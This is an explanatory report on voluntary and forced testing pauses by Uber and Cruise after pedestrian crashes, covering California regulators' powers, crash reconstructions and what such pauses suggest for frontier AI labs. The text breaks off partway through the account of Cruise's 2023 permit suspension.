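# Safety pauses by self-driving car companies, and what they suggest about pauses by AI labs

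## What a testing pause is, and who can order one

Self-driving car companies test unfinished technology on public roads, and several have paused after a crash. Uber paused testing in March 2018 after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise halted its driverless cars across the United States in October 2023 after one seriously injured a pedestrian in San Francisco. In 2026, the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their model training. All four companies paused while racing competitors, which companies don't usually do on their own.

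Outsiders will find it hard to tell why a firm has made such a stop. The firm may be sacrificing test miles or fares, while its rivals carry on, because it takes the danger seriously. Or it may have stopped because it expects a regulator to stop it within days, or because the halted activity was worth little that month. The public announcement can be much the same in every case, so regulators, passengers and rivals have to work out what the stop means and whether it will last once it becomes expensive.

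A *voluntary pause* is a stop the firm chooses while it is still legally free to continue. A *forced suspension* is a stop a public authority orders, for example by suspending a permit. The distinction is legal and reveals little about motive, since a firm that parks its cars the day before it expects an order to stop has still paused voluntarily.

### From safety driver to paid rides

Testing on public roads usually begins with a *safety driver*, a person in the test vehicle who watches the automated system and can take over. The company then removes the safety driver, usually carrying no passengers at first, and finally offers paid driverless rides.

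California's regulations require manufacturers to test with a safety driver, and then without one, before they apply for commercial deployment, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a release from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Cars and other light vehicles need 50,000 test miles in each phase, and heavy trucks need 500,000. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts the total for a light vehicle at 100,000 miles or more before driverless commercial service. The manufacturer must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

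A DMV permit lets a company put the vehicle on the road. To run a passenger service, the company needs a further permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger carriers. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes four programmes, each of which depends on a particular DMV permit:

| CPUC programme | Safety driver in the car? | DMV permit it requires | Fares? |
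|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered pilot | Yes | Testing with a driver | No |
| Driverless pilot | No | Driverless testing | No |
| Drivered deployment | Yes | Deployment | Yes |
| Driverless deployment | No | Deployment | Yes |

A company can have different levels of permission from the two agencies. Nuro, which is preparing a robotaxi service with Uber and Lucid, received a DMV permit for driverless testing in April 2026. Awan (2026) reported that the CPUC permit that followed lets Nuro carry passengers only with a safety driver on board, and that Nuro still could not charge for rides.

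Permits also carry detailed limits. The CPUC's first permit for paid driverless rides, issued to Cruise in June 2022, allowed 30 cars on selected San Francisco streets, at up to 30 miles per hour, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and not in heavy rain or fog. A company or a regulator can tighten any of these limits without ending the service. The *scope* of a pause is the set of places, vehicles and kinds of driving that it stops. A company that has stopped completely can also make a *staged return*, moving from manual driving to supervised driving, then driverless driving, and then paid service.

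### Who can stop a company in California

The California DMV has the most direct power to order a pause. Its *Order to Adopt*, the text of the testing rules adopted in April 2026, allows the department to suspend or revoke a testing permit if it finds that the company's vehicles pose an unreasonable risk of death or injury, or if the company fails to answer a request for information. Covington notes that the department can also revoke deployment permits for unreasonable risk.

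The department normally gives 15 days' written notice before it suspends a testing permit. The company may keep driving during those 15 days, so if it stops then, the pause counts as voluntary rather than forced, though few people would call it a free choice. If the department finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could be finished, it must suspend the permit at once, without notice. The company can demand a hearing within 60 days.

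The DMV can also force a partial suspension by cutting the number of cars, shrinking the area or hours of operation, or requiring a safety driver under certain conditions. These options may make regulators more willing to act, since they no longer have to choose between a complete shutdown and doing nothing.

A pause's *resumption condition* is what must be true before the stopped activity begins again, and who judges whether it is. Under California's testing rules, the DMV lifts an operational restriction once it is satisfied that the company has dealt with the deficiencies. After a full suspension, the company must stop "all testing" on public roads until it "has described how the deficiencies" behind the suspension "have been addressed". The reinstatement section requires only this description and does not mention the DMV's satisfaction, though in practice the DMV would presumably insist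 on being persuaded. Read literally, "all testing" would include a company's supervised testing even if only its driverless permit were suspended.

The CPUC controls passenger service, and much of its power to stop a company follows from the DMV's. Under the CPUC's November 2020 decision creating paid service, a carrier loses its CPUC authority as soon as the DMV suspends its deployment permit, and can't regain it until the DMV restores that permit. One DMV order can therefore stop several services at once. The CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued* lists three Cruise permits as suspended, two for paid service (with and without a driver) and one for the driverless pilot.

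The rules for resuming service after a suspension are less settled. Under the CPUC's 2018 decision on pilots, the commission itself must determine that resuming service is safe. Its 2020 decision on paid service requires only that the DMV act first. In CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated 4 September 2026, Commissioner Matthew Baker acknowledged that the rules offer no clear process. Under the proposal, a carrier would show CPUC staff its restored DMV permit and evidence that it had resolved the problem that led to the suspension. Staff could then reinstate the carrier or refer a disputed case to the commissioners.

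Companies and cities disagreed about when staff at the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) should be able to reinstate suspended permits. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, wanted staff to have that power in every programme. San Francisco's transport agency and airport wanted to limit it to pilot programmes with a safety driver, and to exclude any suspension over safety or over misleading customers or the commission. According to KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles*, the CPUC was still adopting its new rules on 30 October 2026, a day after ride-hail drivers and public employees rallied outside its meeting to demand more say for local governments.

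A service has no autonomous vehicle permit to lose if the commission does not count it as an autonomous vehicle service. In The Rideshare Guy's *How the CPUC Handles AV Permits, Data, and Enforcement*, Pat Tsen, a senior CPUC official, explained why the commission did not count Tesla's robotaxi operation as an autonomous vehicle service.

### Other states and the federal agencies

A state's order applies only within that state, and in 2018 some states had much lighter rules than others. California already required every tester to have a permit. Arizona required no special permit for testing with a safety driver. Governor Doug Ducey had invited testing by executive order in 2015, and in a further order in March 2018 he asked companies for a written statement of compliance before they removed the driver. Pennsylvania had no testing permit either, and relied on the ordinary requirement of a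 licensed driver and on voluntary guidance.

In Arizona, Ducey suspended Uber's testing within days of the Tempe death, which shows that a governor can act even when the rules are light and no agency has a permit to withdraw. But the light rules made it harder to know in advance what would trigger or lift an order. Arizona and Pennsylvania have since diverged. Arizona wrote its approach into law in 2021, while a 2022 Pennsylvania law requires companies to get a certificate from the state transport department.

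The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) is the federal vehicle safety regulator, but it issues no testing permits. It can investigate a suspected defect and, if it finds one, make sure the vehicles come off the road or receive a remedy. For self-driving cars, the remedy may be a software update, so a recall does not necessarily keep them off the road for long.

Since 2021, three years after the Tempe death, NHTSA has also required named companies to report crashes. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company has five days to report a crash with an automated driving system engaged if anyone dies or goes to hospital, or if a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist. The same deadline applies if an airbag deploys or a vehicle needs towing. Most lesser crashes with more than $1,000 of property damage go into a monthly report. A company that reports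 late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. The order gives NHTSA early evidence for an investigation, but it does not stop any cars.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and determines their probable causes. It can only recommend changes. Companies and other agencies do not have to follow its advice, although a detailed public account of what went wrong can be awkward to ignore.

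### Describing a pause

With powers spread across so many bodies, the label "voluntary" or "forced" rarely describes a whole episode. Five facts give a fuller picture.

The *trigger* is the event that led to the stop: a death, a less serious crash, a fault the company found itself, or a warning from a regulator. *Who moved first* is whether the company or the regulator acted first, judged by the dates, and it may differ from state to state. If a company loses its California permits and then parks its cars in Texas, the stop is a forced suspension in California and a voluntary pause in Texas.

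*Scope* shows how much the company gave up. *Length* depends on which step counts as the end, because a staged return gives a pause several possible end dates. Cars may be back on the road under manual control within months, while paying passengers wait for years or never return, so each step needs its own date. The *resumption condition* shows who controls the restart. A company that sets its own condition and judges for itself whether it has met it can resume testing whenever it likes.

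### Judging a pause

A pause is *credible* when outsiders can tell that it is real or, if it is only promised, have good reason to expect it to happen. The most useful sign is a record of the company's activity that someone else holds. Carriers in California's paid programmes must send the CPUC quarterly data on every trip, including the vehicle and the pick-up time, so the data show no trips during a real halt in service. The state's 2026 rules also require companies to report the miles their vehicles travel.

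Federal crash reports are much weaker evidence of a stop. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* cautions that companies do not have to disclose how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. Since June 2025, companies also do not have to file a monthly report for a month without reportable crashes. A missing report could therefore mean that the cars were parked or that they drove thousands of miles without a reportable crash. When a company promises a future pause, there is no activity to measure yet, so the sign to look for is a trigger specific enough that outsiders could tell if the company ignored it.

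A pause is *durable* when it lasts until its resumption condition is met, even as it grows costly. Readers can recognize one if the company published the condition when it stopped and there is evidence at the restart that the condition has been met. A company that finds and fixes the fault in two weeks may have made a durable pause, but one that waits a year and then quietly drops its condition has not.

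A company is *competitively punished* when it loses ground to rivals because of the pause itself rather than the incident before it. Rivals may win its riders, hire its engineers or get the next permit first. These losses are easy to observe, but it is hard to tell whether the pause caused them, since a serious crash can drive away riders and investors even if the company never stops driving. The best comparison would be a competitor that had a similar crash and kept driving. Close matches are rare, so most estimates of the harm from a pause include some of the harm from the crash.

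### What an AI lab could pause

A *frontier AI lab*, a company that trains the most capable general AI models, also works in stages and could stop at any of them. In *pretraining*, the first large stage, a model learns from a mass of data. Later, in *reinforcement learning*, it learns by trial and reward, for example by attempting programming tasks and receiving a score. The lab's staff may then use the model internally for research or to build the next model. The model is released when customers or the public gain access. As with cars, the scope of a pause matters, because a lab that delays a release may still be training the model and using it every day, and a lab that pauses reinforcement learning on one model may continue pretraining another. Customers can see whether a model is on sale, but a pause at an earlier stage is visible mainly to people who work at the company.

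## Uber after the Tempe death, 2018 to 2020

Uber had taken its self-driving cars off the road once before Elaine Herzberg's death. On a Friday night in March 2017, a driver in Tempe turned left into one of Uber's test SUVs and knocked it onto its side. Nobody was seriously hurt, and police cited the other driver. Uber still kept its self-driving cars off the road in Arizona, Pittsburgh and San Francisco that weekend.

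Uber returned its cars to the streets of San Francisco on Monday, according to Reuters' *Uber’s Self-Driving Cars Are Back on the Streets of San Francisco* (2017), and announced the restart in Arizona and Pittsburgh later that day. The company told the Associated Press that it had paused to understand the crash better and now felt confident about resuming. Uber alone decided that it had learned enough. It had lost a weekend of driving, and few people had reason to object, since no one was seriously injured and the car did not appear to be at fault.

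### What went wrong on Mill Avenue

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe. The nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had been driving itself for 19 minutes with one safety driver on board. Uber's fleet had driven the test route about 50,000 times. The fullest public account of the crash is the federal investigators' final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

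The car's radar picked Herzberg up 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet. Full braking at any point in the next 3.5 seconds would have stopped the car in time. Instead, the software kept reclassifying her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None that crossed the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
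| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The reclassifying did so much harm because the software discarded an object's past positions whenever its type changed. It predicted movement by combining those positions with a likely goal for the type (a vehicle would usually continue along its lane). Herzberg was crossing the road the whole time, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement. Unknown objects had no goal either, so the software assumed they would stay where they were.

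Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Yet Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for jaywalkers, and drivers told investigators that they encountered some on test drives.

The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had built in a one-second delay at this point, which it called "action suppression", because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber expected the safety driver to take over during that second, but the software gave no warning when the delay began. After the delay, the software was designed to brake hard only if that would avoid the collision completely. By then it wouldn't, so the software planned a gradual slowdown and sounded an alert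 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car probably would have hit her even without the delay. Uber had limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, and deceleration could increase by only 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the limit. That was longer than the time left. Braking immediately might still have made the impact less severe, and the NTSB criticized Uber's choice not to brake hard when doing so could only reduce the severity of a crash.

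The standard Volvo had automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber's setup switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its own system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed that its sensors worked perfectly, and it had an interest in a good result. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organization, restaged the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Herzberg would quite possibly have survived if the car had been unmodified.

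### One safety driver and a weak safety organization

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and looked up from the last glance about a second before impact. She told investigators she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no such activity. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash.

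It also held Uber responsible for making such a lapse likely. People are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse at it as the machine improves. The safety driver had completed this route 73 times with the software in control. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber had put a second employee in the passenger seat to record what the software did. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording simpler, and it cut the crew to one so that it could put more cars on the road. Other companies, including Cruise, kept two people in the car, according to Fortune (2019). A second person might have spotted Herzberg, and would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television.

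Uber's cars had cameras pointing at the safety driver, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. Between April 2017 and February 2018 the company still caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest, so it knew about the problem months before the crash. Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations acted as safety manager but had no experience in safety management.

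On 13 March, five days before the crash, Uber manager Robbie Miller warned the unit's leaders and company lawyers by email that Uber had damaged a car "nearly every other day in February". In extracts that Fortune (2018) published, Miller also urged the unit to build "a culture rooted in safety". Miller left Uber in March, according to SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018).

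Miller blamed both the drivers and the technology. The cars were hitting things every 15,000 miles, and safety drivers had to take control every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive's summary of his email. He also complained that Uber had been slow to investigate several incidents, including one in which a car drove onto a sidewalk. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he proposed putting a second person back in every car.

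Miller's numbers are hard to reconcile with Uber's records, which the NTSB reviewed. The records list 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's car. Miller may also have counted damage that happened while people were driving. Either way, Uber had reasons from inside the company to slow down before anyone died, and it stopped only after a death. Uber had only five days to act on the email, but it had been running one-person crews for about five months.

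### The stop, from March to May 2018

Uber halted self-driving tests on 19 March, the morning after the crash. The halt covered Tempe, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and Toronto (Korosec, 2018, *Uber Halts All Self-Driving Car Testing After Fatal Accident*). In its statement that day, Uber offered sympathy to the victim's family and cooperation with investigators, but gave no condition for restarting tests. The company later told the NTSB that it had stopped as a precaution while it reviewed its testing procedures and its organization. Toyota and Nvidia also halted tests after the crash.

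Uber's pause in Arizona was voluntary for the first week. Then, on 26 March, Governor Doug Ducey told the state transport department to suspend the company's testing. In a letter to Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, Ducey called police video of the crash "disturbing and alarming" (Schwartz, 2018, *Arizona governor suspends Uber's ability to test self-driving cars*) and the crash itself "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first (Korosec, 2018, *Uber’s Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona’s Governor*). Arizona had about half of Uber's 200 self-driving cars. Ducey had courted the company in late 2016, after California shut down its San Francisco tests because Uber lacked the right permit.

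Ducey's order applied only to Uber. The NTSB noted in November 2019 that Arizona still hadn't changed its rules, so Uber's competitors could test there with the same weaknesses Uber had at the time of the crash.

Uber's California testing permit was due to expire on 31 March. On 27 March, the state's DMV wrote to the company that any new application would have to address the investigations into the Tempe crash, and that Uber might also have to attend a meeting, according to CBS News' *Uber loses self-driving test permit in California*. Uber let the permit lapse. It told Governing that it did so because it knew the department would not consider an application until the investigation was over.

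On 23 May Uber permanently closed its Arizona testing programme and dismissed about 300 test drivers (Pullen, *Uber's Autonomous Driving Program to Shut Down in Arizona Following Fatal Crash*, 2018). The company would not return to the state, regardless of what federal investigators found (Bloomberg, *Uber Plans to Resume Testing Self-Driving Cars in Pittsburgh After Deadly Crash*, 2018). The dismissals made the stop more credible, because a company that has let its trained drivers go can't quietly put the same fleet back on the road a few weeks later.

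### The return to Pittsburgh

Uber originally hoped to restart in Pittsburgh, where its self-driving unit was based, in the summer of 2018. Mayor Bill Peduto objected publicly in May, complaining that he had learned of the plan from social media, although Uber said it had met city officials on 18 May. According to Bloomberg, the mayor wanted Uber to wait until the federal investigation ended, keep its self-driving cars to 25 mph and alert its drivers whenever a car went over the speed limit.

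Uber's planned summer restart didn't happen. By July people were driving Uber's cars while the company kept working on its technology, according to AFP's *Pennsylvania lets Uber self-driving cars back on roads* (2018). This was the first step of a staged return, since a company can collect data from manual driving without letting its software control the car. Uber also laid off about 100 safety drivers in Pittsburgh and San Francisco and replaced them with about 55 "mission specialists", whom it would train for both test tracks and public roads, according to Route Fifty (2018).

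Meanwhile, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when its classification changed and allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber also removed the one-second delay, let the car brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a crash, and quadrupled the maximum rate at which braking could increase. It changed the frequency of its radars so they no longer conflicted with Volvo's, which allowed Volvo's emergency braking to stay on.

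Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with a September 2018 version of the software. It told the NTSB that the car would have recognized Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, started braking with more than four seconds left, and avoided her. The result is encouraging, but Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had spent months studying, so it doesn't show how the software would handle a different unusual situation.

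On 2 November Uber published a 70-page safety report and submitted it to NHTSA. One aim was to win approval to restart testing, according to AASHTO Journal's *Uber Issues Safety Report in Hopes of Restarting Driverless Vehicle Testing*. With the report, Uber released a review of its safety culture that it had commissioned from the law firm LeClairRyan. Five other companies had already published safety reports, but none had included an outside review like this (Eno Center for Transportation, 2018).

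Koopman, a self-driving car safety researcher, thought that Uber was taking its safety culture seriously and that its new approach to road testing seemed "reasonable in light of current practices" (Koopman, 2018). Koopman left open whether Uber, or the industry as a whole, could make its final product safe enough.

Uber applied to Pennsylvania's transport department for a testing permit in November. The department had published testing guidance in July, and its officials told the NTSB that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced the guidance. Applicants had to confirm that they met 12 safety criteria and submit either a federal safety report or a plan for reducing risk. Companies could legally test without a permit, but all six testing in the state had obtained one by the time of the NTSB's report. The department had asked each of them for more information before approving its application.

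The department approved Uber's application for one year, effective 17 December. On 20 December, nine months after the crash, Uber's cars began driving themselves on public roads again.

### What Uber chose and what outsiders checked

Uber restarted with two cars on a one-mile loop, according to The Drive's *Uber Self-Driving Cars Are Back on Public Roads Since Fatal Crash*. They drove only in daylight on weekdays, and not in bad weather, as reported in Associated Press' *Uber resumes autonomous vehicle tests in Pittsburgh* (2018). Before the crash, Uber had tested at night and at up to 45 mph. Most of the new limits were stricter than Pennsylvania's:

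| | Uber's limit | Pennsylvania's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Area | One-mile loop near its offices | Anywhere in Allegheny County |
| Speed | 25 mph | Could go faster with a second person in the car |
| Staff | Two people at all times | One person was enough below 25 mph |
| Passengers | None "for the time being" | No paying passengers |

Uber could have loosened any of these limits as far as the state's conditions allowed without asking for permission again. It could also have given up the permit and legally carried on without it, though that would have embarrassed the company and the officials who had just approved it.

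The state's check was mainly a review of documents. Uber itself decided whether the cars were ready, using a test it designed and ran. The cars had to get through more than 70 scenarios on Uber's test track without a safety-related failure, and Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, said "we are confident we've met that bar", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uber is testing self-driving cars on city streets again* (2018).

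New cameras monitored the safety driver in real time. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. This was a much better safeguard than the occasional video checks before the crash, but the supervisor still worked for Uber. Uber also banned drivers from using mobile devices, even when the car was stopped in traffic, and limited each driver to four hours behind the wheel per shift. Any employee in the unit could now ask to halt testing over a safety concern.

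The outside review of Uber's safety culture mattered more than the track test. Christopher Hart, a former head of the NTSB, took part in the review, and Uber published it. The review recommended unannounced checks on safety drivers and senior managers dedicated to safety. Uber created a separate safety department and hired experienced people to run it. But Uber had commissioned the review, and the reviewers had no power to delay the restart.

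By then, Pittsburgh's government no longer objected. A spokesman for Mayor Peduto told the Los Angeles Times that the city was satisfied and that Uber's tests would not increase the safety risk there. Uber had met the mayor's demand for a 25 mph limit. But it restarted testing 11 months before the NTSB finished its investigation, although Peduto's strictest condition in May had been that the investigation finish first. The NTSB had published only preliminary findings, and the city relied on the improvements Uber had shown it.

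The Information, a technology news site, published Miller's email ten days before the restart. Uber responded that it had "every confidence" in its team's work to return to the road safely, MyJoyOnline reported. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told the Los Angeles Times that "every confidence" was the wrong attitude and that Uber needed "more circumspection and second-guessing". But he was glad that the company had asked Pennsylvania for permission, since "earlier they suggested they might not".

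In Uber's defence, it had added a second person, cut its speed and set up an internal tip line for safety concerns. Meyhofer said that the company had spent nine months making safety "core to everything we do", according to The Hill's *Uber’s self-driving cars back on roads less than year after fatal accident*. But Smith had objected to Uber's attitude, and the company's reply to the email gave the public little reason to think that this attitude had changed. Miller had described specific failures, and a convincing reply would have addressed each of them.

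### From the restart to the sale

Uber told reporters that it would loosen its limits over time. In November 2019, the NTSB found that Uber was still testing only on the one-mile loop, at no more than 25 mph. By that measure, the return was unusually cautious. Uber reported no increase in false alarms after removing the braking delay, but that part of the fix remained unproven at higher speeds because its cars were now driving at little more than half their top speed in Tempe.

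The investigators approved of most of the changes. They judged that keeping Volvo's braking on reduced the risk of testing, and that the second person and the new cameras had begun to address the weak supervision. Their one recommendation to Uber was to finish building its safety management system, a company-wide set of procedures for finding and controlling risks. Uber expected to complete it by 2024, more than five years after its cars returned to the road. The company evidently thought it could build the system while testing, and Pennsylvania did not require it to finish the system first.

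In August 2020 Uber published an expanded safety report and promised to release more safety information. Laing (2020), in *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, described the report as the company's first major attempt to answer the NTSB's criticism. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora, another self-driving developer. Uber had lost time and test miles during the pause, but the sale came two years after the restart, so the pause is very unlikely to have been the only cause.

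### How far the stop was voluntary

How long Uber's pause was voluntary depends on the state. In Arizona it was voluntary for one week. Uber was not free to test there after 26 March, so it had already lost permission when it announced in May that it was leaving for good. In California it could legally have continued testing until its permit expired on 31 March. The expiry was not a suspension, but it had much the same effect, because by Uber's own account the DMV would not have considered a new application until the investigation ended.

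Uber's pause in Pennsylvania is the best evidence that it chose to stop. Associated Press' *Uber approved to resume autonomous car tests in Pittsburgh* (2018) reported that the state had suspended testing after the crash, but this is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's finding that Pennsylvania did not yet have testing guidance in March 2018 and still did not require a permit in 2019. Ducey's order did not apply there either. Uber could probably have legally tested its cars there with safety drivers at any time that spring or summer. Instead, it waited nine months and then applied for a permit it did not legally need.

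Uber was under heavy pressure not to restart testing in Pittsburgh over the city's objections. The mayor had objected in public, federal investigators were still at work, and Uber was preparing to go public in 2019. Restarting anyway would have been legal but reckless, and a second serious crash might have ended the programme. Arizona's suspension order probably added to the pressure by showing that even the friendliest state would act against the company.

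Uber therefore deserves credit for stopping everywhere before anyone ordered it to, but less credit for the length of the pause. It had wanted to return by the summer and didn't, at least partly because the mayor opposed it. The 2017 pause, which Uber chose to end after a weekend, fits this reading, although that crash was far less serious and apparently not Uber's fault. Because Uber named no condition for resuming in March 2018, there is no way to check whether it would have waited until December if the decision had been entirely up to it.

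## Cruise after the San Francisco crash, 2023 to 2024

Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road for three weeks after one of them dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. It stopped them nationwide only after California suspended its permits, though it described the stop as "proactive". Uber, by contrast, had stopped its self-driving tests the morning after the Tempe crash.

Cruise was expanding fast at the time. In August 2023 the CPUC had voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco. *GM's Cruise grounds its entire fleet of driverless vehicles* (Hull and Welch, 2023) reports that by October Cruise had 400 cars operating there and another 200 in Austin, Houston and Phoenix. The expansion had caused friction with the city because the cars sometimes blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. A week after the vote, a Cruise car collided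 with a fire truck, and the DMV asked the company to scale back.

### The crash at Fifth and Market

After the crash, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports in January, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross the far side of the intersection against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, and its driver fled. She tumbled over the Nissan's hood and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.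 The Cruise car had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before the impact.

Exponent concluded that the car might not have been able to avoid the woman even if it had reacted to the first collision, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have avoided her. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) used Exponent's own figures to argue that the car would have avoided her if it had braked when she landed, about 21.5 feet ahead of it and 0.78 seconds before impact. A rough calculation supports this. At 18.4 mph, a car braking hard (at 0.8 g) needs about 14 feet to stop, so the software had roughly a quarter of a second to apply the brakes, which is too short for a person but should be feasible for a computer.

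Koopman also criticized what the car did before the Nissan hit the woman. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be out of the way by the time the car arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software then predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it wasn't designed to treat a likely collision in the next lane as a danger to the car.

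### Why the car pulled over

Cruise's software set the car's response to a collision partly by the point of impact. After a frontal collision like this one, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was. After a side collision, which the software treated as less severe, the car would pull over to the outermost lane before stopping. Pulling over was meant to achieve a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash.

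The software estimated the point of impact from where it had tracked nearby objects just beforehand. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its lidar (laser sensors) could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side collision.

Even then, the car shouldn't have needed to move, since it was already in the outermost lane. But Cruise's map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, so the software started a pullover anyway. The car stood still for less than a tenth of a second and then drove off with the woman underneath, reaching 7.7 mph.

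The car dragged the woman about 20 feet. Her body resisted the car's motion and made a wheel slip, and the software stopped the car because it detected that the wheels were turning by different amounts. The software never recognized that someone was underneath. If it had not detected the wheel problem, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet. Exponent accepted that an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

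Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, while it was still pulling over. One later described seeing the woman thrown onto the hood and hearing the bumps. Koopman argued that the car should have waited for these staff before moving. He suggested that public criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to move its cars out of the way quickly. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) adds that a safety driver in the car could have prevented the dragging.

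### Three weeks of driving

Cruise considered a pause the day after the crash. At 3:45 that morning, an engineering director had told colleagues in an online chat that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. More than 100 employees, including the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, knew about the dragging before the company briefed regulators. Early that afternoon, the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it had a "hot fix", a quick software repair to help the cars detect people underneath them or beyond the area right next to them.

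Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided against a shutdown because they thought the data did not justify one, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Their view had some support, since Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. But the whole fleet used the same software, and the company now knew that a car running it could drive off with a person underneath. The teams had also proposed a clear condition for ending the shutdown, which was to finish the repair.

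That day Cruise also briefed officials from the mayor's office, NHTSA, the DMV and several city agencies. Its staff planned to play a 45-second video that included the dragging and then wait for questions. While preparing for the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer called the car's second movement the "biggest issue", but nobody brought it up with the agency. The engineer playing the video had a poor internet connection at home, and the picture kept freezing or going blank.

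The video played properly only at the last meeting, with San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials. They noticed the movement, asked to see the video again and questioned Cruise about it, so NHTSA and the DMV would probably have asked too if they had seen the footage clearly. NHTSA received a copy within hours of its meeting, but the DMV did not get one until 13 October.

Cruise showed reporters a video that left out the car dragging the woman, and falsely told them the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting her. The communications team kept repeating this claim into the afternoon of 3 October, although its senior members knew by then that it was wrong. Cruise's leaders had decided not to correct the public account, partly because they feared more bad coverage. Forbes reported the dragging on 6 October after a local politician described it.

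By 16 October, officials from the DMV and the California Highway Patrol were accusing Cruise of misleading them. NHTSA opened a safety investigation the same day. Cruise was still asking the DMV to let it run more cars in San Francisco. On 23 October, one of its executives asked a political consultant why the department had gone quiet about the expansion. The consultant reported that the DMV was furious and was considering taking away Cruise's permission to operate.

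The next morning Vogt called the DMV's director and asked whether Cruise could do anything to prevent a suspension. A colleague asked another official for one more day of talks. Quinn Emanuel's account of these calls mentions no offer to park the cars. The DMV issued the suspension order that morning, 22 days after the crash.

### The suspension and the "proactive" pause

The California DMV (2023) gave two reasons in its order. The car's behaviour suggested that Cruise's vehicles might not respond safely in a crash involving a pedestrian. On 3 October, Cruise had also failed to disclose the car's second movement, which made it harder for the department to judge whether the vehicles were safe. According to the order, the video shown that day ended when the car first stopped. Cruise disputed this, and Quinn Emanuel couldn't establish for certain which video the officials had seen.

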